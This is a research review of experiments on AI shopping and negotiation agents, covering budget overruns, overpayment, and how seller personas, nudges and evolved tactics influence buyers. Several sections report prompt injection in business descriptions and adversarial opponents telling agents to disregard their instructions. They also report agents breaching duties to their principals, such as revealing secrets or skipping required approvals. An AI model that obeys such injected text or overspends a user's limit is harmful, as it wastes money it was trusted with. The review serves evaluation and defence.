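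The negotiation score had a correlation of −0.67 with a risk index that averages four problems: going over budget, selling below cost, paying more than retail, and bargaining until time runs out. This is weak support for the idea that better negotiators keep to their limits, because with only six models, two unrelated measures would show a correlation at least that strong about 15% of the time.

In two comparisons, the stronger model went over budget more often, which is evidence against weak reasoning as the main cause of overspending. o3 was the best negotiator overall and won the largest discounts as a buyer, yet it went over budget more than seven times as often as GPT-4o-mini. DeepSeek-R1, which is DeepSeek-V3 with added training in reasoning, went over about three times as often as DeepSeek-V3.

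Luca and colleagues found a similar order in 2026. They ran five models on 350 products, using only the highest and lowest budgets, and told most agents to express an emotion such as anger or happiness. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest out-of-budget rate, at 1.80%, and GPT-4o-mini the lowest, at 0.35%. The buyer and seller were always the same model, so these two buyers faced different sellers. DeepSeek-R1 also ran through Ollama, software for running models locally. Ollama often uses compressed versions of models, and compression may have made DeepSeek-R1 less capable.

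DeepSeek-R1 went over budget more often than GPT-4o-mini even though it closed fewer deals, reaching agreement in about 9% of negotiations against about 12.5%. The formula Luca and colleagues give for the over-budget rate divides by all negotiations, which implies that roughly a fifth of DeepSeek-R1's deals were over budget, compared with about 3% of GPT-4o-mini's.

The models' differing willingness to walk away might explain this better. GPT-4o-mini ended 66% of its negotiations with a rejection. DeepSeek-R1 rejected in only 46% and ran out of turns in another 45%. A buyer that leaves early receives fewer over-budget offers and gives the seller less time to persuade it. Zhu and colleagues saw a related problem in Qwen2.5-7B, which at low budgets often kept bargaining after the seller had named its final price. They counted negotiations unfinished after 30 rounds as rejections, so a higher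 limit might have produced more violations.

The buyer's instructions repeatedly forbid exceeding the budget, so any buyer that exceeds it has failed to follow them. "Imperfect instruction following" therefore describes every such case without identifying the cause, which could be forgetting the limit, misreading a price or giving in to the seller.

### The seller as a rival explanation

The study can't rule out persuasion as a cause of overspending, because every seller was instructed to get the highest possible price and to use effective negotiation strategies. No buyer faced a seller that just stated its price, so there is no baseline for how often these models would have gone over budget without sales talk.

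Sellers had a large effect on prices. With GPT-3.5 as the buyer, changing the seller model moved the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points, compared with at most 2.6 points when GPT-3.5 was the seller and the buyer model changed. Part of the seller effect could come from sellers refusing to lower the price, and part from the reasons they gave. Zhu and colleagues report the discounts for each pairing but don't break down the out-of-budget rates by seller in the same way.

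Other experiments suggest that a negotiator's manner can affect the outcome. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024), models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 bargained with each other, and a model could win substantially more often by pretending to be desperate or acting aggressively. In the study by Luca and colleagues, sellers told to act surprised closed 18% of negotiations, while angry ones closed 6%. But the two groups also lowered their prices at different speeds, so buyers may have been responding to better offers as much as to the emotion.

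Asking the buyer for its budget and the current price just before it accepts would help narrow down the cause of a violation. If it gets both right and accepts anyway, it hasn't misread or forgotten either number, and persuasion becomes a more likely cause.

### Paying too much within the budget

At the high budget, some buyers also wasted money without breaking their limits, by paying more than the retail price listed in their instructions. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and both Qwen models sometimes did this, but the DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 did not. GPT-4o-mini overpaid even though it stayed within budget more reliably than any other model, including o3.

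Zhu and colleagues read a sample of the conversations and found that overpayment often began when the seller asked for the buyer's budget. Many buyers disclosed it. The seller then used that figure as an anchor, a starting point that pulls later offers towards it, and the buyer accepted the higher price without objecting. For example, a Camry buyer that discloses its high budget of $32,394 might accept an offer of $31,000, which is within its budget but $4,005 more than the list price.

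The paper treats the disclosure as disobedience because the buyers had instructions not to reveal their budgets unless necessary. That line appears in the short version of the buyer's instructions in the main text but not in the full version in the appendix. If the researchers used the full version, the buyers had only a general instruction not to reveal their strategy, and some may have disclosed the budget because nothing identified it as secret. The instructions for their opening message also include the budget without any direction to keep it private.

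The researchers also didn't run the same negotiations with the budget hidden from the buyer or blocked from its messages. The conversations make anchoring a convincing explanation, but they don't show how much less buyers would overpay if they didn't reveal their budgets.

Zhu and colleagues describe buyers with larger budgets as settling early. Consistent with this, the average discount fell as the budget rose, with a gap of nearly 9 percentage points between the highest and lowest averages.

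Some of that gap may arise because buyers with lower budgets can only close deals at larger discounts. On the Camry, a buyer needs a discount of at least 10% to stay within the mid budget and 20% to stay within the wholesale budget, but none to stay within the high budget. If the averages cover only completed deals, as they do in the study by Luca and colleagues, the lower budgets would show larger discounts even if all the buyers bargained equally hard. Comparing the retail and high budgets would avoid most of this problem, because neither requires a discount.

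Using a weaker model also cost buyers money. Zhu and colleagues compared buyer models facing the same seller, DeepSeek-R1, on 39 cases in which every pairing compared had reached a deal. GPT-3.5 got an average discount of 3.0%, while DeepSeek-R1 as a buyer got 6.1%. GPT-3.5 paid about 2% more on average, or nearly $30,000 per purchase. The dollar difference was that large only because the products included real estate.

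## The same buyers against five kinds of seller

Every seller in the 2025 consumer-market experiments was told to push for a high price, so the experiments had no neutral seller for comparison. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, kept the products and the buyers the same and changed the seller. Most of the buyers offered more than their budget at least three times as often to a stubborn seller as to a neutral one.

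The paper is mainly about a buyer that the team trained to bargain and tested against different sellers to see how well the training held up. The appendix also gives results for 15 other buyers, counting some models twice, with reasoning on and off. The strongest is OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which newer models have since overtaken.

### One set of products, five sellers

The products are Amazon listings from the dataset used in *Measuring Bargaining Abilities of LLMs* (Xia, He and colleagues, 2024). As in the study by Zhu and colleagues, only the buyer is given its budget and only the seller is given its cost.

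Liu and colleagues set aside 128 products for testing. In the main tests, each buyer negotiated four times over each product, or 512 times with each seller. Some tests were smaller. The published standard errors imply about 256 negotiations, or two per product, between GPT-5.4 and the two harshest sellers.

The buyer opens, and each side can send up to six messages. A message has three parts: a private thought, a short remark to the other side, and a formal move (offer a price, reject, accept or quit). The formal move states the price, so no second model has to work out what the agents agreed on, which removes the problem with the judge in that study. Software also stops the seller from selling below cost.

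Four of the five sellers are the same model, Qwen3-30B-Instruct from the Chinese company Alibaba, with different instructions:

- The neutral seller has orders to get the highest price it can and has no set personality.
- The begging seller has the same orders, and must also act extremely sad and desperate and plead at every turn.
- The insulting seller must use insults, threats and harsh language to intimidate the buyer.
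- The unyielding seller must be stubborn, praise its own position and refuse almost every offer.

The fifth seller is GPT-5.4 with high reasoning, apparently with no added personality. Only seven of the buyers faced it.

The buyer's instructions are to reach a deal at the lowest possible price "in limited turns", and to quit if the product costs more than the buyer's budget. A buyer that is running out of messages therefore has a reason to raise its offer even if the seller says nothing persuasive.

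### What price overshoot counts

Liu and colleagues' budget measure is the price overshoot rate, the share of negotiations in which the buyer proposes a price above its budget. Such an offer ends the negotiation at once, so each negotiation can contain at most one.

A buyer can overshoot without buying anything. With the unyielding seller, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B overshot in 266 of its 512 negotiations (52%), but only one ended in a deal. The out-of-budget rates in the last section counted only accepted deals, so they aren't comparable with these overshoot rates. A buyer that often offers too much to sellers who refuse would have a high overshoot rate but a low out-of-budget rate.

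Over-budget offers still matter because the seller can accept an offer as soon as the buyer makes it. If the buyer were a real agent with the power to pay, only the seller's refusal would prevent it from overspending.

Like the out-of-budget rate, the overshoot rate ignores the size of the overrun.

### Overshoot rates with each seller

| Buyer | Neutral | Begging | Insulting | Unyielding | GPT-5.4 as seller |
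|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 15.62% | 10.16% | 36.91% | 51.95% | not tested |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct, untrained | 10.35% | 7.81% | 18.95% | 36.72% | 32.40% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.20% | 0.59% | 2.15% | 4.88% | 1.20% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The neutral column is the closest thing here to a baseline. Subtracting it from the others gives the change that came with each kind of seller. The standard error of a difference combines the errors of the two rates. For Llama with the unyielding seller, it is:

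√(1.60² + 2.21²) ≈ 2.7 percentage points

| Buyer | Begging | Insulting | Unyielding | GPT-5.4 as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | −5.5 ± 2.1 | +21.3 ± 2.7 | +36.3 ± 2.7 | not tested |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct, untrained | −2.5 ± 1.5 | +8.6 ± 2.0 | +26.4 ± 2.3 | +22.1 ± 3.1 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | +0.4 ± 0.4 | +2.0 ± 0.7 | +4.7 ± 1.0 | +1.0 ± 0.7 |

For Llama and Qwen, the increases with the insulting and unyielding sellers are far too large to be chance. Kimi's increases are smaller and rest on few cases. It overshot in 25 negotiations with the unyielding seller and in one with the neutral seller. Of all 16 buyers, including the trained one, 14 overshot more with the unyielding seller than with the neutral one, and the same 14 did so with the insulting seller.

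Pleading didn't raise the rate. Nine of the 16 buyers overshot less with the begging seller than with the neutral one, four overshot more and three had the same rate. Llama's drop of 5.5 points is about 2.6 standard errors, which would usually count as a real effect. But the standard errors for the individual rates are probably too small, because they were calculated as if all 512 negotiations were independent, and each product was negotiated four times. If the four runs for a product always had the same outcome, the standard errors would double and Llama's drop could easily be chance. Its increase with the unyielding seller would still be more than six standard errors.

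### Buyers that walked away

GPT-5.4 with high reasoning reached a deal in 91.8% of its negotiations with the neutral seller and in 6.6% with the unyielding one, yet it never offered more than its budget. It usually bought nothing from the unyielding seller, which is the right result when the seller won't accept an affordable price. With only about 256 negotiations, the true rate of over-budget offers could still be as high as roughly 1%.

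A second test also found that recent models rarely break their limits. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had 13 models bargain with a simulated opponent whose prices came from a formula. A language model put the opponent's moves into words but couldn't change them. A third of the negotiations, 600 for each model, had no feasible deal. Twelve models never agreed to a deal in these negotiations, and Qwen3.6-Plus did so once. The models played sellers as well as buyers, so in some of these cases the limit was a minimum price.

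One opponent in that test used hardball tactics and pressuring language. Most of the models kept less of the available gain against it than against any other opponent.

The count of infeasible agreements can also miss over-limit offers. Zhang and colleagues report that GLM-5.1 breached its own limit in some infeasible negotiations, although none of them ended in an agreement. A measure like price overshoot would have registered those breaches.

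The bargaining paper's main and appendix tables give different rewards for GPT-5.4 with the two harshest sellers. The reward is the amount the buyer saves below its budget, as a share of the gap between the budget and the seller's cost. It is 0 if there is no deal and −1 if the buyer offers more than its budget or formats a reply badly.

| GPT-5.4 as buyer | Reward in main table | Reward in appendix |
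|---|---|---|
| Insulting seller, high reasoning | 0.126 | 0.227 |
| Insulting seller, no reasoning | 0.089 | 0.188 |
| Unyielding seller, high reasoning | −0.001 | 0.026 |
| Unyielding seller, no reasoning | −0.019 | 0.004 |

The rewards for the neutral and begging sellers match. Liu and colleagues don't explain the difference, and the two tables may come from different sets of runs. Overshoot with these sellers appears only in the appendix. In the main table, the average of −0.001 means the high-reasoning buyer received some penalties with the unyielding seller. The table doesn't give the reasons for these penalties, which may all have been for formatting.

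### The case that sellers wear buyers down

One reading of the results is that hostility and stubbornness work as persuasion, so a buyer that has been insulted or refused several times gives in and offers more than it should. The insulting seller is the best evidence for this, because its added instructions cover only its manner, not prices or refusals. With that seller, Llama's overshoot rate more than doubled and Qwen's nearly doubled.

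Other experiments have also found that AI negotiators make concessions to anger, but in these the buyer was angry and the seller conceded. In *EvoEmo* (2025), buyers that stayed angry or disgusted often saved more than buyers with no set emotion. The effect varied by seller and was very small with Gemini-2.5-Pro. Luca and colleagues found that sellers cut their prices about twice as fast for angry buyers as for neutral ones, but the angry buyers gained little because they closed only 0.39% of their negotiations.

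*TERMS-Bench* adds some evidence that an opponent's wording can affect how well a model bargains even when it has no influence on the opponent's pricing. Some of the simulated opponents used a tone that reflected their true stance, and others used a muted tone. All 13 models did worse against the first group, by 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points of the available gain. Zhang and colleagues suggest that warm language led the models to concede too much and that pressuring language made their bargaining brittle. The models got worse prices, but the paper doesn't report a matching effect on how often they broke their limits.

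If words alone push buyers past their limits, it is odd that pleading did not, since feigned desperation worked against GPT-4 in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*. The newer buyers may be less susceptible to desperation, or it may affect the price they pay without pushing them past a limit. Pleading may also be weaker pressure than abuse. The overshoot rates can't distinguish between these explanations.

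### The case that refusals create the opportunity

On the other reading, a seller that refuses affordable offers keeps the negotiation going, which gives the buyer more chances to go over budget, and the seller's words matter little. The unyielding seller's instructions fit this reading best, since they tell it to refuse almost everything.

Suppose a buyer has a 3% chance of going over budget each time it makes an offer. If the seller accepts its second offer, the chance of an overshoot is about 6%. If the seller refuses everything and the buyer makes six offers, the chance is about 17%:

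1 − 0.97² ≈ 5.9%

1 − 0.97⁶ ≈ 16.7%

The buyer is equally careful in both cases. It just has three times as many chances to make the mistake.

This could account for much of Llama's increase. If Llama typically made two offers to the neutral seller and six to the unyielding one, repetition alone would raise its rate from 15.6% to about 40%. The recorded rate was 52%. For untrained Qwen, the same calculation gives 28%, and the recorded rate was 37%. The two-offer figure is an assumption based on one published negotiation, and some buyers will have quit before their sixth offer.

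The rest of the increase could come from how bargaining works. Buyers usually start low and raise their offers after each refusal, so their later offers are closer to their budget. A buyer that has offered its whole budget can repeat the offer, lower it, quit or overspend. Buyers reach that point more often with a stubborn seller.

The deal rates offer another way to check this, because a buyer has a chance to overshoot mainly when it hasn't closed an affordable deal. The table shows how often each of the two weaker buyers failed to reach a deal, and what share of those failures involved an overshoot.

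| Seller | Llama: no deal | Llama: overshoots as a share of these | Qwen: no deal | Qwen: overshoots as a share of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 25.2% | 62% | 26.6% | 39% |
| Begging | 28.7% | 35% | 40.6% | 19% |
| Insulting | 75.4% | 49% | 64.7% | 29% |
| Unyielding | 99.8% | 52% | 99.2% | 37% |
| GPT-5.4 | not tested | not tested | 39.5% | 82% |

Counted this way, neither buyer went over budget in a larger share of its failed negotiations with the insulting or unyielding seller than with the neutral one, though those two sellers produced many more failures. The calculation assumes every deal was within budget. If all the overshoots with the neutral seller were instead over-budget deals, the 62% and 39% would fall to 38% and 28%, and the unyielding seller would look somewhat worse than the neutral one.

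The failed negotiations also differ between sellers. With a neutral seller, the buyer mostly fails on hard cases, where its budget is close to or below the seller's cost, but with the unyielding seller it fails on nearly everything, including products with plenty of room for a deal. Overshoots should be rarer in those easy cases, so a similar overshoot rate among failed negotiations across sellers could hide a real effect of the seller's manner.

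At most about 8% of the negotiations had no affordable price, since GPT-5.4 closed deals without any overshoots in 91.8% of its negotiations with the neutral seller. The products were the same for every seller, so these infeasible deals can't explain why the rates differ between sellers.

Untrained Qwen went over budget in 32% of its negotiations with the GPT-5.4 seller, nearly as often as with the unyielding seller, even though GPT-5.4 neither insulted it nor had orders to be stubborn. GPT-5.4 also seems to have held out for higher prices. When GPT-5.4 played both buyer and seller, it reached a deal about as often as it had when buying from the neutral seller (91.4% against 91.8%), but its reward as buyer fell from 0.402 to 0.182.

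That fits the refusal explanation, but the number of refusals can't explain everything. Untrained Qwen failed to reach a deal about equally often with the begging seller and with GPT-5.4, yet its overshoot rate was four times higher with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 may have made better arguments. It may also have kept naming prices just above the buyer's last offer, which would raise the buyer's offers more than flat refusals would.

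*Faithful Delegates?* (Dylan Liu, 2026) provides some outside evidence that price moves matter. The benchmark tested 17 models on 205 situations, such as refund disputes and purchases of used goods. Each situation ran with several bargaining tactics. Some changed only what the other side said, while others also changed how it moved its price.

An extreme opening offer followed by slow concessions raised the share of negotiations with a breach of duty by 6 percentage points. False urgency changed it by 1 point and an invented legal limit by 0 points, both well within the range of chance. Injected instructions, which aren't a form of persuasion, had the largest effect, at 16 points.

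Breaches there include revealing the principal's secrets or skipping a required approval, and most of the models rarely breached the limit itself. The tactics also didn't include insults or pleading. The result therefore makes the refusal interpretation of the bargaining paper more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

### Why the results can't decide between them

Liu and colleagues changed each seller by adding a paragraph to its instructions. The same model wrote each seller's messages and set its prices, so a new personality could change both. Both changes were intended for the unyielding seller, since refusing offers is part of that role.

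It probably happened with the insulting seller too. GPT-5.4 with high reasoning never overshot, but its deal rate fell from 91.8% with the neutral seller to 63.7% with the insulting one. The seller may have refused affordable offers more often, or the buyer may have quit sooner when insulted. The published totals don't separate refusals from walkouts.

In the study by Luca and colleagues, the sellers' price cuts also varied with their emotion. Naming an emotion in the agents' prompts, without advice on how to bargain, was enough to change how often they reached a deal. With these prompts, neutral buyers reached deals with 8.6% of angry sellers, compared with 18.7% of neutral ones.

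The paper gives overall deal and overshoot rates, but not how many offers each seller refused or at what prices. Those figures would help distinguish between the readings. Comparing negotiations that happened to follow similar price paths would still be weaker evidence than an experiment that fixed the prices and changed only the words.

Both effects could also occur together. A seller that refuses an affordable offer gives the buyer an opportunity to overspend, and an insult in the same message might make the buyer more likely to do so. The increase in overshoot then couldn't be split neatly into a part due to refusals and a part due to words.

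### The buyer that thought $60 was within $56

Numerical slips may be a simpler cause of some over-budget offers. Liu and colleagues published one full negotiation by the untrained Qwen buyer, and it contains a clear slip. The product is a bottle of men's cologne with a list price of $70. The buyer's budget is $56 and the seller's cost is $23.24.

The buyer opens at $50. The seller, in its neutral role, refuses and says it would take $60. In its private thought, the buyer describes $60 as "still within my budget ($56)" and plans a counteroffer slightly below $60, aiming to settle near $56. It tells the seller that $60 is too high and offers $56, calling this its maximum. The seller accepts.

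The buyer compared 60 with 56 incorrectly, but the purchase stayed within budget. The buyer had put both numbers in one sentence, so it hadn't forgotten the limit or misread the price. The seller had named a figure but hadn't otherwise tried to persuade it. By the definitions used so far, this is a competence error made during a negotiation.

The buyer could easily have acted on its belief and offered $60, which would have put it $4 over budget and made the negotiation count as an overshoot. An observer who saw only the offer might then have blamed the seller's refusal of $50. The buyer could make this kind of mistake with any of the five sellers, and more often with those that refuse more offers, because each refusal gives it another price to compare with its budget.

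The buyer still paid far more than it needed to. It bought the cologne for $56, saving none of the $32.76 between its budget and the seller's cost, while the trained buyer in the same paper paid $30. The buyer that paid $56 also told the seller its maximum, as many buyers in the study by Zhu and colleagues did.

One negotiation can't show how common such slips are, and the researchers chose this one to illustrate weak bargaining. They don't report how many over-budget offers followed a mistaken comparison. The buyers' private thoughts are limited evidence of this because they can differ from what the buyers say and offer. In this example, the buyer's thought treated $60 as affordable, but its message called $60 too high and it offered exactly its budget. The reverse could also happen, with a buyer stating its limit correctly in its thoughts and then offering more.

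## Sellers and web pages built to influence the agent

The begging, insulting and unyielding sellers were ordinary models instructed to play those roles, and each role could affect their prices as well as their words. Other experiments put the pressure in a business's description, on a shop's web page, in tactics an opponent finds by trial and error, or in instructions from the company running the agent. Few of these experiments gave the buyer a spending limit, so most of their evidence concerns where agents send money and how much value they lose.

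### Microsoft's simulated market

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a market in which AI agents handle both sides of every purchase. The larger version has 100 customer agents and 300 business agents. The team, mostly from Microsoft, ran it with Mexican restaurants and with contractors. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two features, such as a plate of flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searches for businesses, asks them questions, receives priced offers and pays for one.

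The customers' agents had instructions to meet every requirement at the lowest price, and they knew the average price of the items, but the paper describes no binding spending limit. The study measured payments to manipulative businesses and lost customer welfare, but not budget violations.

Welfare here is the sum of what each customer gains:

customer's gain = value of a suitable order − price paid

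A suitable order is worth twice the average price of its items, and an order that lacks any required item or feature is worth nothing. If the flautas cost $11 on average, a suitable order is worth $22. Three possible purchases show why lost welfare is a poor guide to overspending:

| Purchase | Price | Customer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest suitable restaurant | $10 | $12 |
| Dearer suitable restaurant | $13 | $9 |
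| Restaurant without live music | $8 | −$8 |

The customer who spends least ends up worst off. A customer who buys from the more expensive suitable restaurant overpays by $3 and loses $3 of welfare, but the two measures differ once the total includes unsuitable orders.

### Fake credentials, alarming claims and injected instructions

To test manipulation, Bansal and colleagues added five kinds of text to some of the business descriptions and compared them with an honest description. The last column shows how each kind is classified under the definitions used so far.

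| Condition | What the added text does | Type of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Lists awards and certificates the business doesn't have | Deception |
| Social proof | Invents reviews and customer numbers | Deception |
| Loss aversion | Warns of health problems at rival businesses | Deception with an appeal to fear |
| Basic injection | Poses as a system instruction to choose this business | Prompt injection |
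| Strong injection | Poses as an emergency notice, makes false claims about rivals and forbids contact with them | Prompt injection with deception |

Every condition includes a false claim or a fake instruction, so none is persuasion alone. The paper calls the first three psychological manipulation, but they don't show whether honest sales talk would have worked.

The researchers counted how many of three possible payments went to the manipulating business. None of the texts had much effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually averaged fewer than one such payment, although the strong injection raised Gemini's average to 1.6 in the restaurant market.

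GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, did much worse. Injected instructions often led them to send all their payments to the manipulator. Fake credentials and invented reviews also increased payments, most clearly from the two small models, but their effect was less extreme than that of injection.

Qwen3-14B also paid manipulators very little, but because it was bad at using the market and often failed to pay anyone. In the seven runs the researchers read, it sometimes stopped before paying and sometimes bought too much without any criteria for choosing. A low count of misdirected payments can therefore come from incompetence as well as from resistance to manipulation.

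All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have replaced the best of them. The manipulative text was also fixed in advance, so a business could not see that a false certificate had failed and try something else.

### Taking the first acceptable offer

Agents that resisted manipulation could still choose carelessly. When several businesses sent offers, agents accepted the first one in 60% to 100% of cases and hardly ever accepted the third. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had resisted every manipulative text, took the first offer every time in some conditions, as did GPT-4o. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of being first at 10 to 30 times, but the smallest gap they report is 4.5 times, with GPT-4.1 choosing the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time.

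A seller can exploit this habit by replying first, without saying anything persuasive or false. If one restaurant offers flautas for $13 within a second and another offers them for $10 a moment later, an agent that has already bought from the first has overpaid by $3. By the definitions used here, this is closer to a competence error than to persuasion, because the agent buys before comparing prices.

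It is less clear how much money this habit costs. A related test of whether a business's place in the search results mattered used three identical businesses. If the offers in the test described above were also identical, taking the first one cost the customer nothing. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also came very close to the best possible welfare when the search gave them the three most suitable businesses, so choosing hastily can't have lost them much in that case.

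The loss is probably larger when an agent has many poor options. In the restaurant market, raising the number of search results from three to 100 reduced customer welfare by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models still contacted only a few businesses. The researchers hypothesize that more results led agents to contact less suitable businesses and accept their early offers. The drop in welfare again does not separate the effect of high prices from that of unsuitable orders.

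### Nudges on shopping pages

Shops also influence buyers through nudges, which are cues that steer a choice without forbidding any option, such as a "best seller" label or a low-stock notice. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a system called ABxLab to test how agents respond to nudges. ABxLab intercepts web pages and edits them before the agent reads them. The team ran 17 agents through more than 80,000 trials on a realistic shopping site, randomly varying prices, ratings and nudges.

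Random assignment lets researchers tell whether a nudge caused a choice. Suppose an agent chooses a desk lamp labelled "best seller" over another lamp, and the labelled lamp is also the better one. The agent could have chosen it because of the label or because of its quality. If the researchers put the label on each lamp in a random half of the trials, the lamps' other qualities balance out, and any remaining preference for the labelled lamp comes from the label. The insulting seller's effect was hard to interpret because the seller could also lower its price or refuse an offer while changing its tone. This test avoids that problem because it has no seller.

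The researchers measured each effect as the percentage-point change in the probability that an agent chose a product. They estimated it with the products' original ratings and prices, then with equal ratings, and then with both equal. The nudges, which included appeals to authority, popularity and scarcity, as well as incentives and negative wording, consistently shifted the agents' choices even when the products were otherwise identical. Price, rating and position on the page also had strong effects. People who faced the same manipulations were far less sensitive to them.

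This is better evidence for the influence of wording than anything in the bargaining experiments, but it concerns which product an agent picks. If two lamps cost the same, choosing the one with the label wastes no money. A nudge leads to overpayment only if it moves the agent to a more expensive product that is no better for the user. Some nudges also carry information. If a shopper knows nothing else about two lamps, a true claim that one is popular is some reason to prefer it.

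The agents also treated user preferences, such as a tight budget, "almost like hard rules". Agents that follow such a rule would be hard to steer towards a more expensive lamp, though they might also reject a much better lamp that costs a dollar more. The result is encouraging, but a tight budget in this test was a preference that guided the choice of product. Cherep and colleagues did not report how often agents exceeded a set amount, or whether a seller could have persuaded them to break the rule.

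### Opponents that search for what works

A seller with money at stake would try several tactics and keep whichever earned the most. Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, built an opponent that does this. They started with GPT-5.2 and a plain instruction to maximise its own payoff, generated variations of that instruction, played each one against a target model and kept the most profitable. After five rounds of at most 12 variations each, they ran the best one in 20 new games against the same target. The search used only the opponent's profit, so the researchers did not have to specify which tactics to try.

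Two of the four games involve something like a purchase. In the trade game, the good is worth 80 to the buyer and costs the seller 40. The published messages come from an opponent trying to rent a processor cheaply, so the target is the seller. In the funding game, two players can pay for a shared project that costs 100 and is worth 70 to each of them. A target that contributes more than 70 has paid more than the project is worth to it, so this game is the closer parallel to an overspending buyer.

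The players' combined gain in either game is at most 40, so if the opponent gains more than 40 on average, the target has on average lost money it could have kept by refusing.

| Target | Trade, before search | Trade, after | Funding, before search | Funding, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 29.10 | 60.26 | 14.50 | 70.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.65 | 48.75 | 21.00 | 45.50 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 24.55 | 48.50 | 17.25 | 39.00 |
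| GLM-4.6 | 24.80 | 45.25 | 16.00 | 37.75 |
| Kimi-K2 | 19.68 | 40.50 | 19.75 | 30.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17.85 | 36.75 | 16.50 | 31.30 |

Before the search, every target did reasonably well. Afterwards, five of the six sold below cost on average in the trade game, though Kimi-K2 did so only narrowly. In the funding game, GPT-OSS-120B paid the full 100 in all 20 games while its opponent paid nothing. Qwen3-32B also lost money on average.

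GPT-5.2's average result makes it look the safest and hides how badly it did when it agreed to a deal. In a third game, two players divide 100 and each has costs of 30, so any agreement leaves a combined gain of 40. On average, GPT-5.2 lost 13.10 and its opponent gained 39.10. The average combined gain was therefore 26, which implies that GPT-5.2 reached an agreement in 13 of the 20 games and refused in seven. It lost nothing when it refused, but it lost an average of about 20 when it agreed, nearly as bad a result as the weaker models had.

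These losses resemble overspending a budget, but the targets had no explicit rule against accepting a loss. They knew what the good or project was worth to them and had instructions to maximise their own payoff. A buyer clearly told never to exceed a limit might have resisted better.

### How much of it was persuasion

Wang and colleagues write that the opponent relied mainly on negotiation tactics, such as urgency and plausible constraints, rather than prompt injection. They sorted the messages from the four games into 21 groups and published an example of each. Some examples are ordinary bargaining, such as a low opening offer or an appeal to fairness. Others contain false information, such as an invented market rate or a made-up fault in the display. But in six of the 21 examples, the opponent tells the target to disregard its earlier instructions or strategy, which is prompt injection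 as defined here.

The paper doesn't report how much profit came from each group, so the large gains can't be attributed to persuasion alone. The results do show that a search for profit without other constraints mixes persuasion, deception and injection. A defence against only one of the three would leave sellers free to use the other two.

*EvoEmo* also targeted the seller, but with a gentler form of search. It evolved the sequence of emotions that a buyer expressed, keeping sequences that led to a deal, saved money and took fewer rounds. The sellers were ordinary models with no emotional instructions. One passage describes sellers learning manipulative tactics through the optimisation, but the set-up optimised only buyers, so any sales tactics those sellers used can't have come from the search.

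In one test, average buyer savings rose from 11.4% after one round of evolution to 41.7% after five. Fixed emotions had barely affected Gemini 2.5 Pro as a seller, but it gave larger discounts to buyers with an evolved sequence of emotions. A test that used only fixed emotions would have made this model look hard to influence. The buyers practised against the same sellers they later faced, so the gains might be smaller against an unfamiliar one.

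### Whether acted roles understate a real seller

In both of these studies, the optimised side tried to make a seller accept less. Overspending is more likely when the seller is optimised to make the buyer pay more. *Learning to Sell* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained such a seller. It started with Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the model that had played the begging, insulting and unyielding roles, and rewarded it for the profit it made selling three similar products to three buyers at once.

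Before training, the model captured 18.4% of the profit available at list prices, counting only runs in which it broke no rules. After training, it captured 42.5%, ahead of GPT-5.4 at 31.5%. It did this while selling slightly fewer products, so it earned far more on each sale.

One of its negotiations shows the pressure on a buyer that keeps to its limit. A video recorder cost the seller $55.99, and the buyer privately valued it at $147.60. The seller turned down an offer for a cheaper model and quoted $160 for this one. The buyer offered $140, and the seller accepted. The buyer stayed $7.60 under its limit but gave up 92% of the room between the seller's cost and its own maximum:

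($140 − $55.99) ÷ ($147.60 − $55.99) ≈ 92%

Some of the trained seller's extra profit came from finding the right customer rather than from persuasion. It sold a product to the buyer who valued it most in 68.7% of its sales, up from 54.4% before training. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a seller with one product and several buyers also improved both its persuasion and its choice of customer. *Learning to Sell* measures only the seller's performance, not how often buyers exceeded their own valuations. Its buyers were models already trained to bargain, and they committed few rule violations in advance checks.

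Tests with acted roles therefore probably understate how much money a motivated seller could extract. The untrained Qwen model was the weakest seller in the comparison, behind even GPT-5.4-mini, and a paragraph about being stubborn or rude doesn't let it learn what works. Wang and colleagues' comparison is more direct because they used the same model as the opponent before and after the search, and it gained more from every target afterwards. Their search was also small enough for many businesses to afford. A seller that knew which model its customers used could practise on that model in private.

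A profit-seeking seller might cause more overpayment but fewer budget violations than the acted sellers did. The unyielding seller kept refusing offers, which gave buyers more chances to exceed their limits. A seller that wants to make money has reason to accept a good offer within the buyer's limit, which ends the negotiation before the buyer goes over. The trained seller sold 64.7% of its products, whereas the unyielding one sold almost nothing. Violations might not fall, however, if a profit-seeking seller learned to recognise buyers that would exceed their limits.

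An experiment could test whether sellers can persuade shopping agents to overspend. It would train a seller for profit against buyers with fixed budgets and count every offer above the limit. To isolate persuasion, it would also have to block false claims and injected instructions, because rewarding a seller only for profit does not discourage either.

### When the agent's own platform does the pushing

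Sometimes sellers influence the agent through the company that runs it. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues at Princeton and the University of Washington had 23 models act as flight-booking assistants. The operator's instructions encouraged the models to favour sponsoring airlines but didn't require it. Each model chose between a sponsored flight and a comparable one at roughly half the price.

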